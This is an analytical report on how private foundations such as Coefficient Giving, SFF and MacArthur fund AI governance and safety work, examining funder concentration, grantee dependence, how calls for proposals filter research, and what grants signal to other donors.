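# Power between foundations and grantees in AI governance

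## Who funds AI governance work, and why do funders hold the stronger position?

AI governance covers the laws, technical standards, company rules and international agreements that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Think tanks, university centres, advocacy groups and training programmes make up the field. Most of them sell little or nothing, so they rely on outside money to pay salaries, and much of it comes from private foundations and wealthy individuals. Because many groups seek money from a few funders, the funders' choices affect which questions the field studies and who gets to study them.

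The funders divide roughly by what worries them. Catastrophic-risk funders want to prevent extreme harm from advanced AI, such as engineered pandemics or systems that escape human control. Public-interest technology funders, including the Ford and MacArthur foundations and Omidyar Network, care mainly about rights, accountability and the social effects of AI.

Work on catastrophic AI risk has relied on a handful of donors from the start. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, begin their history with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2000, and a small circle of private donors. Larger sums came in 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the newly founded Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy built up a grant programme on AI risk from 2016, which had given $330 million by 2023 and made it the sector's main grantmaker. Open Philanthropy,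 renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The sector mostly paid for technical research until late 2022, but funders and grantees moved much of their attention to policy after the release of ChatGPT.

### How a grant works

In its plainest sense, a foundation is an organisation that gives away private wealth as grants. But Petzinger points out in *Pragmatism, Partnerships, and Persuasion* that neither American nor British law defines the word concretely, and that foundations may make grants, run their own programmes or raise money from others. A grant is money given for an agreed purpose that the recipient does not have to repay. Some grants pay for one project, while an unrestricted grant, also called general operating support, can be spent on anything within the grantee's mission. A grantee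 deals with a program officer, the foundation employee who finds, assesses and recommends grants in one area.

Funders often make the first contact. Coefficient Giving's staff usually find grants through their own research, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide from a small grantmaking platform. Groups can also answer a published call for proposals or send a short expression of interest, as they did for one Open Philanthropy programme. The program officer then reads the plan and budget, questions the applicants and consults outsiders. Campos and Schiff note that grantmakers in this field rely on external experts because few people on any foundation's staff can judge proposals in very narrow specialities.

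Approval can rest with very few people. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active sign-off from one person besides the main investigator, according to its September 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In one case, staff took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will draw mathematicians into AI safety. Other funders take longer. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which the investor Jaan Tallinn has financed since 2019, closed applications for its main 2026 round in April and published its recommendations at the end of September. A recommendation from SFF does not guarantee payment. In October it withdrew one because of the recipient's public statements, and its donors declined to pay the remaining money.

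A grantee does the funded work, reports on it and asks for more money as the grant runs out. Renewals can be far larger than earlier grants. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, recently received a recommendation for $68 million over three years, more than double its support from Coefficient over the previous four. Renewal is also when a grantee has the most to lose, because a refusal then puts people out of work, while a refusal of the first grant only stops a plan from starting.

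### The funders in late 2026

Manifund's bulletin of 1 November 2026 lists thirteen funders of AI safety, which includes both governance and technical research. The table shows the eleven that expect to give $10 million or more this year. The amounts measure different things, so the last column matters as much as they do.

| Funder | Where the money comes from | 2026 figure | What the figure counts |
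|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Good Ventures | $1 billion | Planned giving on catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | $250 million | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donors it advises | $200 million | An aim on a hiring page since taken down |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $100 million | A ceiling that also covers animal welfare and other causes |
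| Astralis Foundation | Over a dozen donors; British and Swedish | $100 million | A target; over $60 million "mobilized" by August |
| SFF | Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Dustin Moskovitz | $64 million | Recommendations in the main round |
| Lightcone Commons | Several donors, including Tallinn and Moskovitz | $45 million | The platform's own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | $40 million | Private communication to Manifund |
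| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $20 million | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | Donors, including Coefficient | $11 million | Ten months of grants, projected to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | The German investor Jan Beckers | $10 million | One year's share of €50 million over three to seven years |

Three of these funders are European, and all three have grown or arrived recently. Astralis pays for AI policy capacity in Europe and for international cooperation in Asia. Beckers launched the GTR fund only in September 2026. Several foundations also give together through the European AI and Society Fund, which supports work on rights and accountability.

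The newest source of funding is wealth from AI companies. In June the OpenAI Foundation described its list of AI resilience grants, worth more than $130 million, as nearly final, but it had not published the list by 1 November. Company staff may come to matter more as donors. In *Two Coefficient Givings Beat One Twice as Big*, Lewars (2026) describes a potential AI windfall for philanthropy of $37 billion or more.

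This report has no comparable tally for the public-interest technology funders, so the percentages that follow cover only the catastrophic-risk side. Manifund leaves these funders out, and the web page for the MacArthur Foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest* programme gives no budget, though it states that the foundation's field support goes to "a limited number of anchor organizations". Several American foundations in this group also give jointly through the Humanity AI initiative. A civil rights group that gets most of its income from Ford could be just as dependent as a biosecurity group that gets most of its income from Coefficient, but these totals would not show it.

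### How concentrated the money is

The amounts in Manifund's 2025 column total about $566 million, of which Coefficient gave $409 million, or 72%. The expected amounts for 2026 total about $1.85 billion, and Coefficient's share falls to 54%. The 2026 share is much less certain because it depends on whether the other funders give what they hope to. If the OpenAI Foundation and Longview each gave half the amount in the table, Coefficient's share would be 61%.

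Both sums have flaws that skew them in different directions. Some dollars are counted twice, as when Coefficient pays BlueDot and BlueDot makes grants of its own. Astralis has no entry for 2025, although it was already giving by then, so Coefficient's true share that year was a little lower. Counting organisations also hides how often the same people fund them. Of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its 2026 main round, Moskovitz is paying $29 million, and he also donates to Lightcone Commons. A group that Coefficient turned down and SFF then accepted may therefore have been judged by different people but funded by the same donor.

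Coefficient Giving also helps direct other donors' money. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it reported that its staff advised more than 20 other donors. It also described itself and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy, and invited new funders to correct its blind spots.

Coefficient measures its own growth by the money it commits each year, and a commitment can cover several years of spending, as Epoch's does. Coefficient reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, and that it is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Manifund's $409 million figure comes instead from Coefficient's public grant lists, and combines $324 million from the fund for AI with $85 million from a fund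 for catastrophic risks more generally.

The public lists also lag behind actual giving. By mid-October they showed about $287 million for 2026 across those two funds, and they left out Coefficient's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation named Resolution. An estimate based on published grants would have put the year's giving at less than a third of its real pace.

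Trace, a grants database that Manifund launched in August 2026, held $3.5 billion of AI safety funding by November, in more than 4,900 grants from over 800 funders, with dated grants going back to 2007. The $409 million Coefficient gave in 2025 equals about 12% of that recorded total. Manifund warns that AI assigns most of the cause labels and that the data include best guesses for funders that do not report. Trace has $47 million on record for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund but itemises only 9% of it. Coefficient's lead is far larger than any plausible error, but the data are too rough to give a precise percentage for AI governance, as distinct from AI safety as a whole.

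### Why dependence gives power

A funder can supply a large share of the money without having much power over its grantees, just as a supermarket chain can sell most of a town's bread without having any hold over a customer who can walk to the baker. The funder's power comes from the grantees' dependence on it. The standard theory of such dependence comes from the study of business. In *The External Control of Organizations*, Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) examined how outsiders constrain an organisation through the resources it needs. Three conditions determine how strong the constraint is: how much the resource matters to the organisation, how far one outside party controls who gets it, and whether the organisation could find a substitute.

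*More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013) summarises the older, underlying idea that A has power over B when A controls something that B values and cannot get elsewhere. A's power over B is the same thing as B's dependence on A. Both parties can also have power over each other if each controls something the other needs.

The theory has a mixed record as a research programme. Wry and colleagues reviewed every study in 29 leading journals that cited the book between 1978 and 2011, and found that the vast majority cited it without using its argument. Where researchers did test its predictions about mergers, joint ventures, shared board members and the replacement of chief executives, the results largely supported them. Most of that evidence concerns companies. Applying the theory to charities and their donors is reasonable, but there is less evidence for it. One of the book's own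 case studies looked at American defence contractors, whose position is closer to a grantee's because their main customer is a single government.

An AI governance group is badly placed on all three conditions. Grants pay for nearly everything it does. A foundation answers to no customers, voters or shareholders when it decides where the money goes. Alternative funders are scarcer in policy work than in other charitable work, because a donor's identity affects the grantee's standing. For example, Coefficient says that a conservative group benefits from recognisably conservative funders and that a group working on European policy benefits from European ones. Such groups may be able to use only two or three funders from a long list.

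Suppose a policy institute has a budget of $2 million, with $1.4 million coming from one funder and the rest from several smaller donors. No other funder in the field gives more than $300,000 to any one group. If the main grant ends, the institute needs at least five new funders to replace it before its reserves run out. Otherwise it shrinks to less than a third of its size.

For a funder that gives $1 billion a year, the institute's $1.4 million is only 0.14% of the budget. The institute cannot threaten to leave, because its departure would barely affect the funder's finances. Its position is weak because no one else could give it that much money. If a second funder were willing to pay the whole $1.4 million, most of the danger would be gone, even though the institute would still get 70% of its income from one source.

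The invented institute could protect itself by capping the share of its income that comes from any one funder. Coefficient reports that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source. If the institute refused to take more than half its income from its main funder, its $600,000 from other donors would allow it to accept only $600,000 more. It would have to run on $1.2 million, losing $800,000 a year until it found new donors. This is also why Coefficient tells prospective donors that a dollar from them can unlock about a dollar from Good Ventures.

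Looking for new donors takes work that the main funder never sees. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, the announcement of a public database of funding opportunities, describes applicants filling in slightly different forms for five funders who all ask the same questions. In a $1 million grant round that the people behind the database ran in 2026, only 33 of the 581 projects that applied got money, about $30,000 each on average. The invented institute would need 47 grants of that size to replace its main funder.

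A monopsony is a market with only one buyer, such as the labour market in a town with a single employer, who can pay less because workers have nowhere else to apply. Lewars applies the idea to Coefficient by analogy, and proposes testing it by asking whether anyone else could become a grantee's majority funder if the present one withdrew. In Lewars's judgement, often nobody could. Lewars has a declared conflict of interest, running an advisory firm for donors and a fund of its own. Lewars's claim that Coefficient gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost any other funder is also somewhat too strong. Manifund's 2025 figures support it for SFF, but Coefficient outspent Longview by only about seven to one, and its lead over the OpenAI Foundation is only four to one on the 2026 projections.

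A foundation also differs from the employer in a one-employer town, who profits from low wages, because it gains nothing by paying less for research. Coefficient has lately been urging its strongest grantees to ask for larger budgets and pay higher salaries. A dominant funder instead influences which work happens, who does it and on what terms.

Funders exercise that influence in three roles. As gatekeepers, they decide which people, questions and organisations get the resources to enter the field or stay in it. As sources of legitimacy, they make other donors, employers and officials take their grantees more seriously, because the funder's reputation extends to the grantee. As connectors, they introduce grantees to people they could not easily reach alone. These roles strengthen one another. According to Wry and colleagues, Pfeffer and Salancik held that legitimacy matters mainly when the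 party that confers it also controls money or information, and a large foundation controls both.

Some of this power needs no bargaining, and research on older foundations helps explain it. In *Philanthropic Foundations and the Exercise of Power*, Dula, Paarlberg and Adeyeri coded 219 journal articles according to four "faces" of power, with some articles counted under more than one. A quarter of the articles dealt with coercion, the direct demand to comply or face consequences. Manipulation, which here means control over what counts as an important or acceptable issue, appeared in 34%. Two thirds dealt with domination, in which a hierarchy and its values come to seem natural to everyone inside it. Only 6% dealt with subjectification, the slow shaping of how people see themselves, which is hard to observe.

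These percentages measure what scholars write about, and foundations may use their power in quite different proportions. The sample is also heavily skewed, with five funders (Carnegie, Rockefeller, Ford, Gates and Soros) appearing in 35% of the articles, and it includes only work in English. Ford is active in AI, but the literature is much less informative about a field where one living couple supplies most of the largest funder's money.

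Dula and colleagues add a fifth category, "power-with", for cases in which foundations and grantees combine their power to pursue a shared goal. The category is useful because foundations also depend on grantees. They cannot do the work themselves, and they need grantees' expertise, credibility with officials and researchers, and results that justify the money. Coefficient writes that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. SFF now asks a panel of outside organisations for non-binding opinions on disputed grants. The panel includes the Center for AI Safety and FAR AI, which depend on grants themselves.

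How much power a funder has over a grantee depends on how replaceable the grantee is. Redwood Research pioneered methods for controlling untrustworthy AI systems, and few could match its specialist record when Coefficient's staff recommended more than $70 million for it over two years. A new policy group with four employees has no such record, and in governance it may struggle to build one. Campos and Schiff observe that work against rare catastrophes produces few measurable results, whereas an environmental charity can point to cleaner water or lower emissions. Without measurable results, a grantee that loses its main funder has little proof of its worth to show the next one, and the program officer's opinion of it carries more weight.

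## How does choosing whom to fund shape the work that gets done?

A foundation has usually ruled out most possible projects before a program officer reads any applications. By then its staff have decided which problem the money is for, what counts as work on it, who may apply, who will judge, and how large and long the grants will be. Most of the people excluded by this gatekeeping never apply, so even a full list of rejections would miss them. Published calls for proposals are the next best evidence, because in them the funder says what it wants before applicants begin to adapt.

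### Defining the problem

*Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals run by Astralis Foundation with Macroscopic Ventures, offered about $10 million for work on what countries other than the United States and China can do about advanced AI. The deadline was 23 October 2026. The funders forecast that AI systems able to automate AI research will probably arrive within a decade, and that each generation could then build the next one faster. They argue that the first such systems will almost certainly be American or Chinese, but that middle powers have leverage through chip supply chains, capital, diplomacy and talent. They want projects that help governments recognise the stakes, gain leverage and use it to make AI safer.

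Suppose a researcher expects AI to spread slowly and wants to study how Canadian agencies use software to decide benefit claims. That is a reasonable question about AI in a middle power, but it has no obvious place in this call. The researcher will probably read the opening and look elsewhere, so nobody at Astralis needs to reject the project. The funders' example countries, which include Britain, Germany, Japan and Singapore, are all rich. The funders add that their list is not fixed, but a researcher in Brazil or Indonesia, unlike one in Switzerland, has to argue that their country belongs on it.

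The MacArthur Foundation, by contrast, regards evaluation, auditing and accountability as essential to governing AI, and gives priority to organisations that put considerations such as human rights, equity and safety at the centre of their work. The Canadian study would fit these priorities more easily, while a forecast of when AI will automate AI research would probably fit them badly.

A funder's definition of a problem can also make some work on a subject eligible and exclude the rest. In June 2026 Coefficient Giving offered $10 million to $30 million for work on AI and global health. According to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), a notice about the call, the money was for research, policy, implementation and field-building, and expressly not for new AI tools aimed at specific health outcomes. A team that helps health ministries prepare for apps that read chest X-rays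 could apply, but a team with such an app could not. Mousa, the program officer who announced the call, added that research without a clear path to impact was unlikely to get money.

### Writing the scope

The scope of a funding call sets out which work on a problem is acceptable, and it can rank topics as well as exclude them. Coefficient Giving set aside about $40 million for its 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research, which listed 21 research areas. Staff starred the eight they were especially eager to fund. They marked three with a dagger to indicate a high bar, and encouraged applicants with several ideas to avoid those. Work outside the list could still win a grant but had lower priority. Every project had to study large language models, the systems behind chatbots, or offer insights that might transfer to them.

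The daggers marked more transparent model designs, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. One of the call's two stated motivations was to find safety techniques that would still work on superintelligent systems, and the staff wrote that they were far from confident that any existing technique would. The scope therefore discouraged conceptual work and new approaches, even though both seemed necessary by the funder's own reasoning. The reason may be practical, since a reviewer can check an experiment more easily than a new research agenda, in which case the scope favoured work that is easy to judge.

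Coefficient also acknowledged that its list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with", and the staff did not present it as a ranking of what matters most. The staff's expertise helped set the scope, which then attracted applicants whose work the staff already understood. A funder could repeat this pattern for years without intending to.

Some funders also name what they will not pay for. In a 2026 call on the safety of systems in which many AI agents interact, the Cooperative AI Foundation ruled out purely philosophical or policy work with no path to technical use. It also excluded research on power concentration and unequal access to capable agents, which it treated as a separate agenda. A topic that one funder excludes may still find funding elsewhere. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* covers a closely related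 problem, which Longview considers possibly one of the most important and neglected of our time. But Longview is worried about a small group gaining extreme control over everyone else, so a project on tenants who must bargain with a landlord's much better AI agent could fit neither call.

### Deciding who may apply

MacArthur does not currently accept unsolicited proposals, although it welcomes ideas. A group its staff have never met has to come to their notice another way, perhaps through a conference or an existing grantee. Not every public-interest technology funder works this way. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals*, a $10 million round launched in September 2026, is aimed at American community groups that have not usually seen themselves as having a role in AI.

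Coefficient has tried both open calls and staff-led searches in AI governance. Its 2024 call let anyone send a short expression of interest, and by October of that year applications had overwhelmed the staff. They explained in an update to Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* that they had raised the bar instead of closing the call, and would now reject some proposals they would previously have taken further. The call closed in January 2026, and staff wrote in the closing notice on Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance that they would spend more of their time finding and filling gaps themselves. That may well produce better grants, but it also means that someone the staff don't know who has a good idea depends on the staff having spotted the same gap.

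Even while the call was open, Coefficient favoured some applicants over others. It looked for project leaders with a record of high-quality research, generally preferred those working with established institutions, and discouraged new organisations with broad aims. Groups that wanted unrestricted money had to show that their plans stayed close to their past successes. Coefficient also said that familiarity with its broad perspective on AI would probably improve an applicant's chances, though it expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff. The suggested reading included works on AI takeover and a list of research that its governance team had found valuable.

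Each of these preferences is a sensible way to predict good work. Together they help people already in the field, and a person's record in the field depends partly on earlier grants. Coefficient does not always apply them. Mousa describes its call on AI and global health as open to people who had never worked on the future of AI and to proposals for new organisations.

### Choosing the judges

Reviewers have different ideas of good work, and applicants rarely learn what they are. As an exception, Manifund's *grantmaking ai* names the reviewers for a 2026 grant round and describes some of their preferences. Gavin Leech, who co-founded the research firm Arb, wants critiques, evaluations and "weird maybe-cool ideas", so an applicant with an odd project knows who might like it. Astralis likewise named the two people who drafted its call and six advisers, including the computer scientist Yoshua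 Bengio.

Coefficient's governance call did not name the outside advisers its staff could consult, and the staff planned to give no feedback on most expressions of interest. A group rejected without feedback could not tell whether the reason was its topic, its plan or the staff's workload, so it could not know whether to revise the idea or drop it. Giving no feedback saves the funder time, but it disadvantages applicants and leaves outsiders unable to check which kinds of work a funder turns down.

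### Setting the size and length of grants

Coefficient usually preferred to start governance grantees at $200,000 to $2 million a year, and suggested that smaller projects ideally go to other funders. A law lecturer who needs $40,000 for a summer of interviews would have a project too small for that programme. The project would fit Manifund's round, which offered grants of $5,000 to $50,000 and didn't require applicants to have a legal entity, but Manifund turned most applicants away.

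The first AI governance grants typically lasted one or two years, long enough for a report or a detailed policy proposal. But a study of whether an AI law changes how companies behave might need five years of data, so a researcher who starts one on a two-year grant is counting on the grant being renewed.

Rules about overheads also favour some kinds of institution. In its technical call, Coefficient limited indirect costs, such as buildings and administration, to 10% of a project's direct costs. On a project with $500,000 of direct costs, a university that normally charges 50% would receive $50,000 for overheads instead of $250,000, unless it could accept the money as a gift on which it waives overheads, which Coefficient was willing to consider. The limit would have little effect on a small nonprofit working from a shared office.

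When a funder's staff have their own idea for a project, they can set aside the published terms that outside applicants must meet. In 2019 Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The later governance call would typically have excluded a new organisation with several lines of work.

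### What funders ask for when they pay for "AI for good"

A handful of calls can show how filters work, but not how common they are. *Funding AI for Good* (Lin, Kawakami and colleagues, 2026) examined 35 documents from a neighbouring field, "AI for social good", which applies AI to problems such as public health. The documents were 19 calls for proposals and 16 grant announcements from 23 funders, including technology companies, foundations and government agencies, and represented about $410 million.

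The researchers used reflexive thematic analysis, which involves reading texts closely, labelling passages and interpreting them to build themes. They looked at how each document described social good, AI's part in it, the results funders wanted, and how funders expected projects to reach them. They then placed their findings on a spectrum from techno-centric, where funders start from what the technology can do, to balanced, where they give equal weight to understanding the problem and the people who have it.

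Most of the documents called for using AI on problems too large for any single intervention to solve. Several presented AI's benefits as certain and gave little detail about the particular place or people involved, while others focused on a narrower problem and acknowledged risks. Funders often asked for technical products, though some also wanted evidence of benefit to the community. When they expected community involvement, they nearly always asked only for consultation, often late in the project. For example, a clinic might know that its patients miss appointments because of the bus timetable. If it were only consulted, it could comment on the design of a tool that predicts missed appointments, but it could not redirect the money to transport.

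Lin and colleagues studied the wording of funding documents and did not track what happened to the projects. Their sample covers funders based in Western countries, and other readers might classify some of the documents differently. They also cite earlier interviews in which staff of community organisations said funders' agendas heavily influenced which problems projects addressed and which solutions they tried. The two kinds of evidence are consistent, but neither shows how many projects would have been different under a different call for proposals. Coefficient's refusal to pay for new health tools also shows that a funder can have the opposite preference.

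### Work that funders do not require

Funders shape a field through what their grant conditions omit as well as what they require. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) make this argument in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* about independent checks on AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of deployed systems across these regions in a decade. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. Even if every check had covered a different one of those algorithms, more than 90% of them would have gone unexamined.

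Galdon Clavell and Magaard blame a lack of funded demand. Governments seldom require audits, and the pair say no major funder of consequential AI in these regions makes independent evaluation a condition of its money. Development banks and foundations fund many of the systems, so they could impose that condition where no regulator does. One unpublished audit found that a national system, which scored 3.9 million children for welfare risk using 280 variables, was in practice detecting poverty.

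Both authors work for Eticas, which carries out such audits and would gain from the rule they propose. They draw largely on its own projects, and they disclose this. Their evidence also complicates the claim that funding is the root of the problem. The child-welfare audit was paid for, and Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the report has never been published. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana but failed because it could not get access. A funder's condition would help most if it also covered access and publication.

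Some funders already pay for part of this work. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned and, with Eticas, published an audit of Robot Laura, a Brazilian hospital system that predicts when patients will deteriorate. Germany's development agency backed thirteen lighter assessments, and MacArthur funds research on auditing as a field. Funders could also require access for auditors as a condition of paying for a particular system, an obligation that a grant for auditing research does not create.

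### The case for selection

Choosing whom to fund is a foundation's job. If it gave out money by lottery or to whoever asked first, it would probably fund a lot of weak work. A clear scope also spares applicants wasted effort. Coefficient suggested that applicants spend no more than an hour on a governance expression of interest, and asked only those who passed that stage for a full proposal, which takes two to six hours. If 100 groups applied and 20 went forward, they would spend at most 220 hours in total, compared with up to 600 if every group wrote a full proposal.

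Scarcity of money used to be another strong argument. In the 2024 version of its governance call, Open Philanthropy estimated that philanthropy aimed at catastrophic AI risk came to less than $200 million a year, compared with about $10 billion for climate change in 2022. It warned that some proposals it liked would go unfunded. Expected giving for 2026 is about nine times as high, so the argument is now much weaker. Coefficient raised its bar for funding in October 2024 because it lacked staff time. A staff shortage is harder to defend in a funder of its size, since it could hire more reviewers or let others make some of the decisions, though good reviewers may be hard to find.

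Coefficient could give applicants a second chance by showing their materials, with their permission, to the other donors it advised. Those donors did not act on most of its recommendations, which suggests they used their own judgement. But they had asked to hear about opportunities Coefficient recommended, so a proposal its staff disliked might never have reached them.

### How far money steers the field

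A funder can filter its applicants without steering a whole field, because researchers may get money from companies, universities, government agencies or investment firms instead. A 2026 dataset allows a rough test, which compares the grants for each research area with the number of preprints that match a set of search terms. The dataset records 323 events in AI safety between 2005 and June 2026, including 79 itemised grants worth $764 million.

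Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model, appears to have grown without philanthropy. The number of papers on it rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, yet the dataset contains only about $1 million in grants for it. Its ratio of papers to grant money is 37 times the average. Much of the best-known work came from AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and investors put $50 million into the interpretability start-up Goodfire.

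The 37-fold gap is almost certainly an overestimate, because the dataset covers only a small fraction of the grants in Manifund's database and $84 million of the funding it records has no research area attached. Seven of the 21 research areas in Coefficient's 2025 technical call were under model transparency. If a third of the call's $40 million went to them, interpretability received another $13 million, and the gap shrinks to about threefold. Company research would still explain much of the field's growth, but philanthropy would look far less marginal.

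Funding for AI governance appears to have grown faster than publications. Recorded grants rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. However, preprint counts are a poor measure of output here, because governance researchers often write policy reports, briefings and law articles instead. The grant data also omit 2019, when a funder committed $55 million to the Georgetown centre. That commitment was larger than all the recorded grants from 2020 to 2023 combined (about $34 million), so a single funder's decision could outweigh several years of other governance grants.

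The dataset also shows government money overtaking philanthropy around 2023. That is plausible for 2023 itself, when Britain's £100 million AI taskforce alone was bigger than the combined giving of Open Philanthropy and SFF, at roughly $88 million. Over the whole period, however, the itemised grants include about $415 million from philanthropy and $339 million from governments, and some of the government sums are budgets spread over several years, such as Canada's C$50 million over five. Coefficient's giving in 2025 alone, by Manifund's count, exceeds all the government money in the dataset.

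Government money doesn't reach every topic either. Much of it goes to national AI safety institutes, which Galdon Clavell and Magaard criticise for concentrating on the most advanced models and neglecting systems already in use. A researcher who studies welfare algorithms gains little from a new institute that tests whether chatbots can help build weapons.

Whether funding comes before or after the research also varies. The dataset contains no itemised grants for evaluations (tests of what AI models can do) before 2024, and nearly $97 million from then on, mostly over two years. That money came after the work was already under way. Redwood Research, by contrast, received about $32 million between 2021 and 2023 from Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, a short-lived foundation, but did not set out its agenda for controlling untrustworthy AI until 2023. The funders backed the team before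 its best-known idea existed, so their choice of people mattered more than any list of topics.

Foundations have the most influence over what work gets done when rejected applicants have no other source of funding. Companies wanted better ways to train chatbots from human feedback, and papers on the subject rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, far more than philanthropy could have paid for. But those companies are unlikely to be eager to pay a lawyer to draft liability rules that would apply to them. If the two or three foundations that fund such work consider the project outside their scope, the lawyer may never write the draft.

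## What does a grant signal to others, and when does a funder's name do harm?

When a foundation backs a policy group, outsiders learn something about the group. Another donor learns that a program officer studied its plan and thought it worth the money. A researcher with a job offer can assume the group will make payroll for another year or two. A journalist looking for an expert, or a legislative aide choosing witnesses for a hearing, usually lacks the time to check the group and may take the grant as a sign that someone competent already has. For a new group this endorsement can be worth more than the money, but it can hurt the group if its audience distrusts the funder.

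### How much a grant should change a donor's mind

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update the probability of a belief given new evidence. The size of the update depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false.

In a hypothetical field of 1,000 groups, 200 (20%) do strong work and 800 do weak work. The main funder backs 60% of the strong groups (120) and 10% of the weak ones (80). A donor who knows only that a group has one of these 200 grants should put the chance that it is strong at 120 in 200, or 60%. The funder turned down the other 800 groups, and 80 of those are strong, so a refusal should lower the donor's estimate from 20% to 10%.

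Using odds gives the same answer faster. Strong groups win grants six times as often as weak ones, so a grant raises the odds that a group is strong sixfold, from 1:4 to 6:4.

That multiplier depends on how strict the funder is. If the funder backed 30% of the weak groups instead of 10%, a grant would raise the estimate only to 33%. Coefficient Giving is on track to roughly triple its AI commitments this year, and if its staff approve more weak projects as it grows, each grant will be weaker evidence than before. Even in the original example, 40% of the grantees are weak, so a donor who gives to all of them would waste a good deal of money.

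### When a missing grant means little

Refusals are mostly private, so other donors see only that a group has no grant. The group may never have applied, or it may work on something the funder does not pay for. Suppose half the groups in the example fall outside the main funder's scope and are as good, on average, as the rest. The funder backs 100 of the 500 groups within its scope. Of the 400 it turns down, 10% are strong, as before. Of the 500 outside its scope, 20% are strong, the same share as among all groups, because the funder has not picked out the best ones. A donor who treats all 900 unfunded groups as rejects will underrate more than half of them.

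Conservative groups in the United States have faced this problem. In late 2024, a member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team explained in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Open Philanthropy's staff regularly recommended such work to other donors instead. A conservative group without Good Ventures' money might therefore still have impressed the staff who advise Good Ventures.

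A critic in the same online discussion answered that outside donors declined most of the grants the staff referred to them, so the exclusion still cost these groups money and discouraged founders. lukeprog replied that the staff had consistently found money for such work, and that good proposals were scarcer than funds. The critic had also taken earlier refusals to mean that most of the staff thought a project less cost-effective than the ones they recommended. lukeprog said refusals never meant that, because the staff often disagreed and never decided by majority vote. If people this close to the funder read its refusals so differently, a donor new to the field will probably misread some of them.

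### When a second donor adds nothing

A long list of funders can also mislead. Suppose a second donor in the invented field backs every group that the main funder backs, so a third donor sees two names on each group's website. If the second donor had judged the groups independently and equally well, it would have backed 72 of the 120 strong grantees and 8 of the 80 weak ones, and a group with both names would have a 90% chance of being strong. Because the second donor only copied the main funder, the chance is still 60%.

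In practice, donors often rely partly on other donors' judgment and partly on their own checks. In 2025 Marius Hobbhahn recommended $10,000 for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that pays early-career reporters to cover AI in established newsrooms. Several of its fellows had interviewed him, and he recommended the grant because they had read the research and made fewer factual errors than most journalists. A month later Marcus Abramovitch called Hobbhahn's grant "a great sign" and donated too, but only after talking to Tarbell's director for about an hour and a half, so his gift was partly independent evidence.

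The comments appear in Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page of its grants database that lists 11 funders. Coefficient supplied $23.1 million of the $26 million that Tarbell has received, or 89%, so the number of funders can make approval look broader than it is.

### One funder's advice to other donors

Donors can end up with the same opinions without copying one another if they all take the same advice. In its October 2025 appeal for more AI safety funders, Coefficient Giving offered advice to anyone planning to give at least $250,000 a year. It offered to recommend a portfolio of grants fitted to their interests, help them evaluate opportunities, and introduce them to pooled funds, in which several donors give jointly.

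Coefficient's main argument in the appeal was that it could typically recommend grants to new donors that were two to five times as cost-effective as the least promising AI safety grants Good Ventures would still make. Such grants are still available because some fall outside Good Ventures' scope, and some organizations can't take much more of its money without becoming too dependent on it. Coefficient was estimating the value of its own advice, and it gave no calculation for the two-to-five figure.

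If ten donors follow one recommendation, their ten names reflect only one judgement of the grantee. Even donors who reject many of Coefficient's recommendations are choosing from its list, and few other people could draw up another. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to deploy tens of billions of dollars, most of it held up because there are so few advisers.

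Coefficient's appeal contains a good argument for having more funders that make their own judgements. Coefficient admits there that its staff were slow to act on the view that better AI models had made technical safety research more valuable, and it is glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some of that research. A fund that relied on Coefficient's judgement would probably have been late too.

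### What funders gain from grantees

Funders draw on the reputations of the groups they support. As evidence that philanthropy works, the same appeal quotes praise for Epoch AI from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the investor Nat Friedman, and notes that the British government has cited Epoch's work. It also mentions Cybench, a test of AI models' hacking ability that a Stanford researcher built with Coefficient's support and that evaluators now use before new models are released. None of this proves that officials trusted the work because of who paid for it, since they may have found it useful without knowing about the grant.

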